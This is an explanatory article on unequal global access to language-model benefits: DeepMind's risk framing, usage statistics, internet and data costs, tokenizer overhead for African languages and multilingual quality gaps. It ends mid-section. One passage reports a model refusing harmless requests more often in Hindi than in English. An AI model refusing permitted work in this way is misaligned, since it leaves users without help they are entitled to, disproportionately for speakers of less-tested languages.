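# Unequal access to the benefits of language models

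## What is the risk, and what did its authors claim?

Unequal access to the benefits of language models is the risk that some people and countries gain a great deal from the technology while others gain little, because they lack an internet connection, a suitable device or the skill to use it, or because the models work poorly in their language. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps for a user. An early statement of the risk appears in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that describes 21 risks in six areas.

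The six areas are discrimination and toxic language, information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from chatbots that seem human, and "automation, access, and environmental harms". Unequal access is the last entry in the last area, after energy use, job quality and damage to creative work. Most of the listed harms come from a model's output, such as a slur, somebody's phone number or a wrong dosage, but people harmed by unequal access may never see any output. Weidinger and colleagues illustrated the first five areas with short invented exchanges between a user and a chatbot. They did not do this for the sixth because its harms do not fit into a question and an answer.

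The way language models work helps explain why access to their benefits is unequal. Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. A model learns from text to estimate how likely any sequence of tokens is. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the report, writes this probability distribution as p(w1, w2, …, wn), where each w is a token. The model writes by drawing tokens from the distribution, given what the user has typed. Because the distribution is learned from text, a model tends to do worse in a language it has seen little of. Learning and writing also both take compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, which somebody has to pay for.

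Access to a model is also different from using it or benefiting from it. A farmer with a phone and a signal has access to a free chatbot, even if she never opens it. If she uses it and gets bad advice about a pesticide that leaves her worse off, she has had access and use without benefit. The 2021 paper doesn't separate these ideas. Its heading is "Disparate access to benefits", but two sentences later it discusses the inaccessibility of the technology itself.

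### The argument of 2021

The core claim takes one sentence. Because of differences in internet access, language, skill or hardware, Weidinger and colleagues argue, the benefits of language models will probably not be within equal reach of everybody "who would like to use them". (The heading lists hardware, software and skill. Software then disappears from the text, and language and internet access come in.)

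The four constraints act at different points. People need a connection and a device to reach a model at all, while skill mostly affects what they do with it afterwards. Language can be a barrier at every stage, since a person who shares no language with the model cannot start, and a person whose language it handles badly gets worse answers. Read strictly, the phrase "who would like to use them" excludes anyone who does not want to use a language model, so low use in a country is not by itself an instance of the risk. But some people may lose interest because the product works badly for them, and the strict reading leaves them out.

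The authors argue that unequal access to language models may perpetuate global inequities by favouring some groups over others. They acknowledge that language technology could help people who cannot read, but only those who already have a device, an internet connection and the skill to use the technology.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that almost any breakthrough technology brings uneven benefits and that the problem is not unique to language models. They argue that it still deserves ethical attention because it bears on design choices, such as which languages to train a model in. That choice shifts benefits and burdens between groups of people.

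This reply is sound as far as it goes, since a harm being common does not excuse the people who could reduce it. But it covers only what a developer controls, such as how much Swahili DeepMind includes in its training data, and not whether a village has broadband. The concession also raises the question of whether language models spread their benefits more or less evenly than, say, mobile phones did. The authors don't address this question and were in no position to answer it, because they set out to describe risks and expressly left the benefits to separate work. A reader of the 2021 report therefore learns who might miss out, but almost nothing about how much they would miss.

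### Two feedback loops

Each version of the text describes a different feedback loop, a process whose result strengthens its own cause. The loops are easy to confuse.

The feedback loop described in 2021 works through product developers. Companies can more easily build applications on a language model for groups the model serves reliably, so other groups get fewer good applications. Developers who try to serve those other groups are still limited, because an application can be only as good as the model underneath. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that poorer populations may end up less able to benefit from innovation.

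They do not explain how the result feeds back into the cause. Presumably a group with few good applications uses them less, bringing in less money and supplying less data, so developers have less reason to improve the model for that group. The reasoning also jumps from groups the model serves badly to groups who are poor. The two overlap a great deal, but Icelanders, for example, speak a language with few speakers and are rich. For them, the loop would lead to worse products but not deeper poverty.

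In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues replaced this with a feedback loop involving infrastructure and money. Language models require broadband or compute. Poorer and more remote people may have neither, which would leave them unable to use productivity tools such as personal virtual assistants. Wealthier people use the tools, gain economically and pull further ahead. This would happen even if the model worked equally well in every language. The gap reinforces itself only if falling behind makes the tools harder to afford, so a fast enough drop in the price of connections and of running a model would weaken the loop.

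The distinction matters because the two problems need different solutions. Better training data would weaken the feedback loop described in 2021, but it wouldn't help a household without an internet connection. Cheap broadband would bring that household online, though the product might still work poorly for the people in it.

### From "observed" to "anticipated"

Weidinger and colleagues also reclassified the risk between the two versions. In 2021 they labelled it "observed", with a standard note calling it a well-documented problem. In 2022 they listed it under "anticipated risks", which they define as risks that nobody has yet observed in language models but that are likely enough to merit attention. They also renamed the area "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms", dropping the word "access". They give no reason for either change.

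The later label fits the evidence better. On harmful stereotypes, the 2021 paper could cite tests in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. On unequal access, it offered a chain of plausible steps, most of them qualified with "may", and no measured case of a group that had fallen behind because of a language model. The 2022 paper still classed lower performance in some languages as an observed risk, listed separately under discrimination, but treated the economic consequences as a forecast. It noted that nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled training data for Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers.

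In the 2022 paper, each observed risk gets its own discussion of evidence and mitigation, while anticipated risks get a less detailed outline. Moving unequal access to the anticipated risks therefore left readers with less information about solutions.

### Does technology drive "global" inequality?

Both versions end the argument with the same supporting claim, that technological progress is the single biggest driver of increasing global income inequality. They cite research by economists at the International Monetary Fund. *Technology Widening Rich-Poor Gap* (Jaumotte, 2007), an early summary for general readers, reports that technological progress alone explains most of the rise in the Gini coefficient since the early 1980s. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a population shares its income, from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it.

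In the full study, which the DeepMind paper cites in its 2013 form, the economists assembled data on 51 countries, 20 developed and 31 developing, for the years 1981 to 2003. They related changes in each country's Gini coefficient to trade, foreign investment, credit, education, the make-up of employment and technology. They used the share of information and communications equipment in a country's capital stock as a stand-in for technology. On average, the Gini coefficient rose by 0.42% a year. Technology contributed 0.74%, more than the whole increase, and globalisation 0.08%, while wider education and the movement of workers out of farming reduced it. In developing countries, the rise was smaller, at 0.27% a year, and technology's contribution was larger, at 0.83%.

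All of these figures concern inequality within countries. The economists used country fixed effects, a statistical method that removes lasting differences between countries and in effect compares each country with its own past. Their finding is "global" only in that they found the pattern in many places. They did not measure the gap between rich and poor countries, or inequality among all the people of the world. Their results are compatible with poor countries catching up while each becomes more unequal internally. They also say that developing countries can gain disproportionately by imitating existing technology.

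This removes much of the support that the DeepMind authors sought from the citation. The IMF data do support the point about skill, since technology raised the demand for skilled workers and favoured mainly the richest fifth of the population. They don't support the idea that a country with poor broadband falls behind one with good broadband. Even within countries, the mechanism differs from the one in the feedback loops, in that people with equal access can benefit unequally. A clerk who uses a computer at work every day can still lose ground because employers now pay more for other people's skills.

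The study's evidence is also weaker than "single biggest driver" suggests. In the economists' preferred model, the link with technology is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and they call their results suggestive rather than definitive. The data stop in 2003, long before today's chatbots. Jaumotte reports that even as the gap widened, incomes rose for all segments of the population in virtually every region, usually faster for those who were already better off. She advises governments to widen access to education and warns against suppressing the technology.

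### Remedies without a threshold

The two DeepMind papers offer fairly general remedies. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues pointed to the choice of training data and model architecture, which influence how well a model handles a language. They also pointed to economic and technical access for developers and users with less purchasing power. Their list of measures for all 21 risks includes regulation, participatory projects to build better datasets, and funding for particular applications. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues added programmes to develop new skills, more inclusive design of applications, and monitoring of the social and economic effects.

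Access for poorer developers is the most interesting of these remedies because it directly addresses the 2021 loop. People who know a neglected group could build for it themselves, although what they built would still have the model's weaknesses. No remedy specifically addresses broadband, which the 2022 loop depends on, beyond a mention of broader economic policy.

Some of the remedies also conflict with measures against malicious use, for which the 2022 paper recommends limiting access to models and monitoring what users do with them. The paper warns that reducing one risk can worsen another, as when filters against toxic language misclassify the speech of marginalised groups. Limits on access raise the same problem, since a rule that keeps out fraudsters can also keep out a small developer in Nairobi.

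Neither paper sets a threshold for how much inequality would be acceptable. In their passages on benchmarks, both discuss when a model is "fair enough" (2021) or "safe enough" (2022) and who should have the authority to decide, but those passages concern how well a model performs. A model could pass any test of that sort and still reach only a tenth of the people who want it. Without a standard for distribution, nobody can say when the risk has become a harm, or when somebody has fixed it.

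### How DeepMind restated the risk

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a later work from the same laboratory, extends the idea to AI assistants that plan and carry out actions for a user. Its chapter on access describes three situations. Some people have no access, for instance because of a paywall. Others have inferior access, such as a slow connection, a free tier with fewer features or an assistant that does not understand their accent. Others have access only to a system that harms them or other people, as when police rely on a tool that mistakes one Black person's face for another's and arrest the wrong person.

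Gabriel and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect inaccessibility. A person faces the direct kind when she cannot use an assistant, and the indirect kind when she cannot get a job, service or public benefit that now requires one. The indirect kind makes the risk more serious than it was in 2021, when a person without a language model only missed out on something new. If a hospital one day takes appointments only through AI assistants, that person would lose access she used to have, and she could no longer realistically choose to go without an assistant.

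Gabriel and colleagues also note that people can benefit from a model they never use, if researchers use it to make a medical discovery. This is a serious reason to worry less about unequal access, and counting users will not capture it. However, they add that such benefits may be shared unequally too, as Covid-19 vaccines reached countries very unequally. They also show that access can fail to bring benefits, citing a scheme that supplied laptops to children in developing countries. It largely failed because its Western planners' expectations of what a laptop could do did not match local conditions. In response, the chapter proposes "design for the margins", in which developers start from the needs of the people at most risk and with least protection, and generalise from there, instead of adapting a finished product for them afterwards.

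This risk is still mostly predicted rather than observed, as it was when Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, reviewed how researchers test for the harms of generative AI. They renamed the risk "unfair distribution of benefits from model access". Their definition keeps hardware, software and skills, adds region, internet speed and devices, and no longer mentions language. Their example is that people with access to generative AI have better hiring and promotion prospects. They mark this example as hypothetical, although the risk was described as well documented in the first report two years earlier. They surveyed the tests they knew of up to October 2023 and found markedly few for social and economic harms. Testing the model alone would not fill that gap, because whether its benefits are distributed fairly can only be observed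 in society. They suggest measuring how widely people use AI tools in different countries and who captures most of the value, which is harder to establish.

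## How unequal is use, and how much do connection and price explain?

Microsoft regularly publishes estimates of what it calls AI user share, the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (software that produces text or images on request) in a given period. Nearly all the products it counts are chatbots. Microsoft compares the Global North (roughly the rich industrial economies, including Japan and South Korea) with the Global South (developing countries, including most of Africa and Latin America).

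The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last comes from the next edition, as the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported it.

| Period | North | South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
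| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between the North and the South grew by almost three percentage points in about a year, while the ratio hardly changed. Use rose by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South, but the North started from a higher level, so similar growth rates added more percentage points there.

The gap in growth between two groups can differ a good deal depending on whether growth is measured in percentage points or relative to each group's starting level. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) described adoption as growing nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South, because it had risen 1.8 percentage points in the North and 1.0 in the South. Relative to starting levels, adoption grew 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South.

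A gap in percentage points tends to widen in the early years of any technology, even when use grows proportionally just as fast in the groups that are behind. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence for the feedback loops that the DeepMind paper described, in which groups that start behind fall further behind. A steady rise in the ratio between the groups' shares would be better evidence, and so far that rise is very small. The South is still more than a year behind, though, since its share in mid-2026 was lower than the North's in early 2025.

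The Global South also has far more people. Microsoft's worldwide figure for the second quarter, 18.8%, implies that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age population, so roughly two-thirds of the people who use generative AI live in the South.

### How Microsoft counts users

In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) estimate AI use in each country. They start with records from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share diagnostic data, and find the share of users in each country who visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They multiply that share by a factor for how common computers and tablets are in the country, then add an estimate for phones based on how the country's web traffic divides between phones and computers.

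Suppose that 20% of a country's Windows users visit an AI service and that the computer factor is 0.5. The estimated share of the population using AI on a computer is then 10%. If phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, the estimate for phones is 15%. Some people use AI on both, and Misra and colleagues estimate this overlap by multiplying the two shares, which gives 1.5%. The AI user share is 10% plus 15% minus 1.5%, or 23.5%.

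More than half of the users in this example are people Microsoft never observed. The method assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as web use, which Misra and colleagues concede is difficult to validate. The assumption is fairly safe in Norway, where a typical phone owner probably has a laptop too. In Zambia, many people have only a phone, and the owner of a Windows computer may well be an office worker or a student. Microsoft's figure for Zambia is too high if people with only a phone use chatbots less than computer owners do, and too low if they use them more, perhaps through an app.

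Several corrections also bring countries' figures closer together. Where few Windows users share their data, as in parts of Europe, Misra and colleagues blend the country's result with the world average. A country with half the average rate of data sharing gets a figure halfway between its own and the world's. They also set a minimum of 0.1 for the computer factor, so that countries with very few computers do not come out unrealistically low. Both steps probably make the measured gap smaller than the true one. Another correction works against some poorer countries. If phones account for a far larger share of a country's web traffic than is usual in its region, they replace its ratio with the regional average.

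Some of the poorest countries have no separate estimate. Nigeria, Ghana and Mali all have a user share of 8.71% in the 2025 paper because they received the same regional average. Data are also limited for Russia, Iran and, in part, China. The broad ranking of countries is more reliable than the estimate for any one country.

That ranking follows income closely. Misra and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between user share and GDP per head (1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly). But some countries with very different incomes have similar user shares. In mid-2025, the share was 25.4% in Jordan, with a GDP per head of about $4,500, and 26.7% in Denmark, with about $68,000.

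### How much of the gap is a missing connection?

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft attributes the divide to electricity, internet access and digital skills. Electricity reaches 98.1% of people in the North and 88.9% in the South. For internet use the figures are 90.1% and 65.7%, and for basic digital skills 70.1% and 48.2%.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the internet explains. Dividing each group's user share by its internet share gives the proportion of connected people who use AI:

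- North: 27.5 ÷ 90.1 = 30.5%
- South: 15.4 ÷ 65.7 = 23.4%

The ratio falls from 1.79 to 1.30. This means that if the South had the North's level of internet access and its connected people kept using AI at the same rate, its user share would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing a little under half of the gap.

This estimate probably overstates what new connections would do. People who are still offline are likely to be poorer and less educated than those already online, and Misra and colleagues accept that they may take up AI more slowly. The inputs also don't match exactly, because user share covers people aged 15 to 64 in 2026, while the internet figures cover the whole population in 2024. Microsoft says it adjusts user share for internet penetration, although the formula in the technical paper has no separate term for it. If internet access does enter the estimate somewhere, part of the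 result of the division comes from Microsoft's own adjustment.

The same calculation is unreliable for the skills figures, because their base is unclear. Microsoft presents them as shares of the population in its chart but as shares of internet users in the source note. If they are shares of the population, people with basic skills are still more likely to use AI in the North than in the South, at 39% against 32%. If they are shares of internet users, the South has the higher rate, at 49% against 44%.

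Misra and colleagues make a stronger claim for connection. Of the 111 countries with their own estimates, the 15 with the lowest internet access had 9% of their working-age population using AI, against 17% across all 111. Among connected people, however, average use was 23% in those 15 countries and 20% in the others. In Pakistan it was 33%, compared with 28% in Germany. Misra and colleagues conclude that demand already exists in the 15 countries and that the main barrier is access.

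Some of this may come from the method, because dividing by a small internet share turns a slight overestimate of the user share into a large one. Burundi is an extreme case in the paper's full table, with 55% of connected people supposedly using AI, compared with 46% in Norway. Burundi's figure comes from dividing an East African average by the country's own very low internet access. Misra and colleagues left such countries out of their group of 15, but Pakistan's estimate may have a milder form of the same error.

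World Bank evidence, however, suggests that lack of connection is not the main obstacle. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, use web traffic data from May 2025 to compare ChatGPT visits per internet user. This measure excludes people who are offline, so it would differ only modestly between countries if connection were the main obstacle. But the average internet user in a high-income country made nearly 50 times as many visits as one in a low-income country, 8 times as many as one in a lower-middle-income country and 3 times as many as one in an upper-middle-income country.

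The two results are partly compatible because they measure different things. Microsoft counts people, so someone who opens a chatbot once a week counts the same as someone who has it open all day. The World Bank counts visits, which depend on both how many people use ChatGPT and how often they use it. If connected people in the North are 1.3 times as likely to use AI, a difference of 3 to 8 times in visits would mean that each user in a rich country visits roughly two to six times as often. That is believable, but differences in frequency can't easily account for the 50-fold difference with the poorest countries, where Microsoft's estimates are also weakest.

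Having an internet connection explains a good part of the gap in who uses AI, perhaps close to half, but much less of the gap in how much users use it.

### One company's users

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, also publishes an AI Usage Index, which is a country's share of Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age population. An index of 1 means that use is in proportion to population. Singapore has an index of 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The index rises with GDP per head, and Mahler and colleagues note that scores in poorer countries are about a tenth of those in high-income ones.

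These differences are much wider than those in Microsoft's data. Singapore is 17 times as high as India on Anthropic's index, but only about 4 times as high on Microsoft's mid-2025 user share. This is again partly because Anthropic measures the amount of use and Microsoft measures the number of users. Claude is also a single product, and its customers may be concentrated in places with many programmers.

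Anthropic's report of March 2026 suggests that use of Claude is becoming more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use rising from 45% to 48%. AI use in general may not show the same worrying trend, because people in different countries choose different products. Mahler and colleagues caution that this partly explains the differences in ChatGPT visits, since OpenAI has less of a presence in China, where other companies dominate. Similarly, if Indonesians took up a rival chatbot faster than they took up Claude, Indonesia would fall in Anthropic's index even though its people were using more AI than before.

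Microsoft's measure largely avoids this problem because it covers many services, and its ratio between North and South has been nearly flat. On balance, the evidence better supports a large and lasting inequality than a rapidly deepening one. However, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell AI, and Microsoft and Anthropic base their figures on private records of their own customers. The ChatGPT traffic data in the World Bank's comparison comes from an outside analytics firm, Semrush.

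The evidence on businesses may be more encouraging. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that adoption among firms in developing countries has risen sharply and now matches the rate in the United States, but that gaps are wider for more complex uses of AI and between large and small firms. This is similar to the pattern among individuals, where there is less inequality in the number of users than in what they do with the technology.

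### What does it cost?

In the Global South, about 34% of people are offline but only 11% lack electricity, so at least two-thirds of those offline could charge a phone. Many of them presumably also live within reach of a mobile signal. For them, likely obstacles include cost and a lack of skills or interest.

In low-income countries, 5 gigabytes of mobile data costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget, according to Mahler and colleagues. Food takes about 60% of the budget, and the data package would use up nearly half of what remains. They argue that this helps explain why even people who can get online by phone make little use of AI. Five gigabytes is a lot for someone who only exchanges text with a chatbot, so the package price overstates the cost of occasional use. It is closer to the cost of using the internet the way people in rich countries do.

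Access also depends on the device. The World Bank reports that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, and that ownership of any mobile phone remains limited in low-income countries. A basic handset usually can't run a chatbot app. Mahler and colleagues see promise in "Small AI", the Bank's term for light applications that still require a smartphone but work on an ordinary one with a poor connection. For example, a farmer could photograph a diseased plant, and the phone would do most of the analysis itself without using much data.

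People who use free chatbots still have to pay for data and a device. A paid plan at $20 a month adds $240 a year, which is about 0.3% of GDP per head in Norway. In Malawi, where GDP per head is about $600, it is 40%, and most households have less to spend than GDP per head suggests. A regional plan at a quarter of the price would still take 10% in Malawi. A single worldwide price therefore excludes nearly everyone in the poorest countries from paid plans, and even a deep discount mainly reaches the better-off.

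People who use AI agents heavily are at the other extreme. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That equals ten years of a $20-a-month subscription, or four times Malawi's annual GDP per head. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers are not typical of workers in rich countries. But Microsoft's user share counts each of them as one user, the same as a student in Lilongwe who asks a free chatbot for help with an essay.

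If agents provide most of the economic benefit, counts of users will increasingly understate the inequality. The South could catch up completely in user share while falling further behind in the amount of AI each person can afford. Falling prices would counter this, at least for any given task, but heavy users may spend the savings on more AI.

### Gaps within countries

National averages also hide differences within countries, such as those between age groups. Misra and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey from early 2024 in which 23% of US adults had used ChatGPT, but only 6% of those aged 65 and over. Both figures are long out of date, and older people may have caught up since.

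Occupation seems to matter most in countries where AI is still spreading. Mahler and colleagues report that technology workers and teachers account for nearly three-quarters of all AI use in middle-income countries, while use in high-income countries is spread across many more jobs. The national figure for a middle-income country may therefore combine a few professions where AI is common with a much larger workforce that has barely used it.

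Mahler and colleagues compare people by education, place and sex using exposure, an estimate of how far the tasks in a person's job overlap with what AI can do. Education is the strongest predictor of exposure, which is much higher in cities than in the countryside. Women are generally more exposed than men because more of them work in clerical, professional and service jobs.

Exposure is an imperfect guide to use. Managers have high exposure but use AI relatively little, and an accounts clerk whose office has no computer cannot use it even if it would suit her work well. The measure also relies on US job descriptions, and a clerk in Dhaka may spend the day quite differently from one in the United States. Women's higher exposure means that many of them do work AI could be applied to, but they may use it more or less than men do.

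## What do language and skill change for those who are connected?

Someone who speaks only Wolof can own a smartphone, have a good signal and still get little out of a chatbot. Wolof is a low-resource language, which means there is little digital text or speech to train models on, however many people speak it. Models generally do worse in such languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers OpenAI and Google models that are now a few generations old. It reports the weakest results in languages such as Wolof and better results in Zulu and Hausa, which have more digital text.

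Developers also run fewer tests in these languages, so they notice fewer of the failures. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic ran its basic safety tests in seven major languages, none native to sub-Saharan Africa, and its harder tests in English only. Even among these seven, the model refused harmless requests more than four times as often in Hindi as in English (0.94% versus 0.21%). Both rates are low, but a company that tested only in English would have missed the difference.

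### The price of a longer message

The way models split text into tokens adds a further handicap. Before training a model, its developers build a fixed vocabulary of tokens from a sample of text. A program called a tokenizer then splits every message into tokens from that vocabulary. Strings that are common in the sample get their own token, while rare ones are split into several. If most of the sample is English, an English word is often a single token and an Amharic word may take many.

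If a message needs k times as many tokens as its English version, it costs k times as much at a fixed price per token. Only 1/k as much text fits within the model's limit on how many tokens it can take in at once. The answer takes about k times as long to write, because the model produces it token by token.

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured this for 20 African languages, using translations of the same texts. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5's tokenizer. The costs, at June 2026 prices, are for a service that handles a million exchanges a month, each with 1,000 words in and 1,000 words out. The last column shows how many words fit within a 128,000-token limit.

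| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | Cost per year | Words that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $183,000 | 105,000 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | $247,000 | 78,000 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | $281,000 | 68,000 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | $339,000 | 57,000 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | $1,345,000 | 14,000 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 8.92 | $1,630,000 | 12,000 |

These ratios compare tokens per word, so they only approximate k, because a translation rarely has as many words as the original. In Zulu, "I love you" is one word, *ngiyakuthanda*. If a tokenizer cut it into five tokens and the English into three, the ratio per word would be 5 but k would be only 1.7. The ratios therefore probably overstate k for languages that build long words and understate it for languages that use more words than English. Somide acknowledges that word counts are unreliable for Amharic, among others. But even if an Amharic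 translation had a third fewer words than the English, k would be almost 5.

Older tokenizers had larger gaps between languages. Somide cites 2023 research by Petrov and colleagues in which the same content took up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Between GPT-4's tokenizer and GPT-5's, the ratio fell from 2.55 to 1.85 for Yoruba and from 9.68 to 7.36 for Amharic, but hardly changed for N'Ko. The Amharic ratio is only 2.47 with Google's Gemma 4, so much of the high ratio in OpenAI's tokenizers comes from the company's choice of vocabulary rather than from the language.

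People who use a free chatbot don't pay this cost directly, but developers who build applications on a model do, which gives them another reason to neglect the groups that the 2021 DeepMind paper raised concerns about. African developers also mostly pay in dollars. By Somide's figures, the fall of the naira between January 2024 and June 2026 raised a Nigerian firm's costs by 51% in every language, including English.

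### How far has the quality gap closed?

In the major languages, the gap has almost disappeared, at least on exams. Microsoft compiled Japanese and English scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 80% and 89%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, GPT-4o's scores in the two languages were six points apart, while Microsoft reports that GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. That two-point lead is too small to show that GPT-5 is better in Japanese, but it suggests that Japanese speakers no longer lose much by using their own language.

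Companies often report an average over 14 languages, most of which have a great deal of text. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists each current Claude model's score in those languages as a percentage of the same model's score in English. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, averages 96.3% but scores 87.0% in Yoruba. Without Yoruba the average would be 97.0%, so a serious weakness in one language lowers it by less than a point. Hausa, Amharic and Wolof are not among the 14, so a model could fail completely in them without changing the average.

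The gap between Yoruba and English is also wider on smaller models. Claude Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is 98.5% of its English score, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5.5, 93.6% for Sonnet 5.5 and 87.0% for Haiku. The best model nearly closes the gap, at least on this test, but people with little money are more likely to use a small one. A Yoruba speaker who can't afford the top model therefore loses more than an English speaker in the same position, because the smaller model is both weaker overall and worse in Yoruba than in English.

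Multiple-choice tests probably make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. A model can read a question in Yoruba, work out the answer in English and reply with a single letter. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that models nearly always reason in English, whatever the question's language. They also compared six versions of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Scores on a multilingual knowledge exam closely followed scores on an English one (a correlation of 0.83) but did not rise with users' ratings of the models' answers (−0.26). The negative sign means little with such a small sample.

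They proposed a test in which the model has to write. The model translates 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English, and a second model judges how much of the meaning survived. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best by a wide margin. It passed 97% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages, 78.5% on a chain of Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and 40% on one that included Quechua and Guarani. Gemma 4 passed 60% and 4% of the time on the last two chains, and several other models scored close to zero on both.

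These results exaggerate the difficulty of a single exchange, because each text goes through five translations. If all five were equally reliable and failed independently, a 78.5% pass rate would mean that each succeeded about 95% of the time. For the South American chain, the figure would be 83%. One failure in twenty is tolerable in small talk but not in advice about a child's medicine. Skorobogat and colleagues tested no Claude model and none of OpenAI's closed models. They also checked their method against users' ratings only in seven major languages, so it may be less reliable for judging how people experience a chatbot in Hausa.

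### Does better language support bring in more users?

Microsoft thinks people use AI more when models get better at their language. Its main example is Japan, where the share of people using AI rose 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with 18% worldwide. Microsoft attributes part of Japan's growth to models' improved Japanese.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. On MMLU, most of the measured improvement in Japanese came between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, before the growth that Microsoft wants to explain. People may need time to notice that a product has improved, but other things were changing too, including national policies and the choice of AI products in Japan, both of which Microsoft mentions. Microsoft's chart of Japanese use also shows when image generation arrived in ChatGPT. El Salvador was also among the 15 fastest-growing countries,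 with a rise of 26%, although its people speak Spanish, which models have long handled well.

South Korea provides somewhat better evidence. Its user share rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. But GPT-5 was also better at most other things. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare people in one country who speak different languages, before and after a model improves in only one of them. Language support plausibly matters a good deal for people who speak no major language, but evidence from Japan and South Korea can't show whether it does, because both are rich, well-connected countries whose languages have many speakers.

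### Where developers put their effort

Japanese speakers are a large and wealthy market, so companies have a reason to serve them. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) examines how development effort is spread across 6,003 languages. It counts the models and datasets for each language on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them, using archived copies from every December from 2020 to 2025. It then relates these counts to the number of speakers, the amount of available text, and social and economic conditions such as education and internet use.

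Models are distributed extremely unequally across languages, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91. If languages are ranked by their number of models, the number falls as a power of the rank, x(k) = C/k^α, where k now stands for the rank. Down to about rank 116, α is 0.89, so doubling the rank cuts the number of models by 46%. Below that, α is 1.69, and doubling the rank cuts the number by 69%. Almost all the languages in the top 116 or so are official languages of a state or an international body.

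Speaker numbers account for only about 30% of the variation in how many models a language has. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Occhini and colleagues found that social and infrastructural conditions predict the number of models even after accounting for the text and data available. This is a correlation, but it fits the 2021 argument that developers neglect groups who are already badly off. Occhini and colleagues also identified 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models although conditions for developing more are favourable. For those languages, neglect seems a better explanation than a lack of text and data.

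Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divide is "widening exponentially", which is true of the number of models in each language but probably not of what users experience. English gained up to 50,000 models a year, while some of the worst-served languages gained about four. However, another English model adds almost nothing for an English speaker, as Occhini and colleagues accept, and one good multilingual model could help Igbo speakers more than hundreds of small ones. The counts also omit the closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which Hugging Face doesn't host. Claude's scores in Yoruba show that a company can nearly close the gap on an exam even while the number of English models grows rapidly.

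### Do people get better with practice?

A person who shares a language with the model may still not know what to ask it or when to doubt the answer. Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of this skill in Claude conversations from one week in February 2026. Conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those by newer users.

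Experienced users might simply bring easier tasks. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, the difference between experienced and newer users fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. These controls rule out some simple explanations, but early users may still have been more able or more technical to begin with. People who found Claude useless may also have left within six months, which would make the remaining users look more skilled even if nobody had learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges both problems.

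Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it may have rated users who write clearly more favourably. A stronger study would follow the same people from their first week onwards and include those who give up.

If people learn by using a chatbot, newcomers in Malawi can catch up with experienced users through practice, provided they can afford it. If the experienced users were different from the start, the gap will not close with time. The difference of 3 to 5 points is also modest, and much smaller than the differences between countries in how much people use AI.

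### Who gains from the same assistant?

Randomised trials give better evidence, because chance decides who gets the AI. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. About half got a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, and the others got a business training guide. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI.

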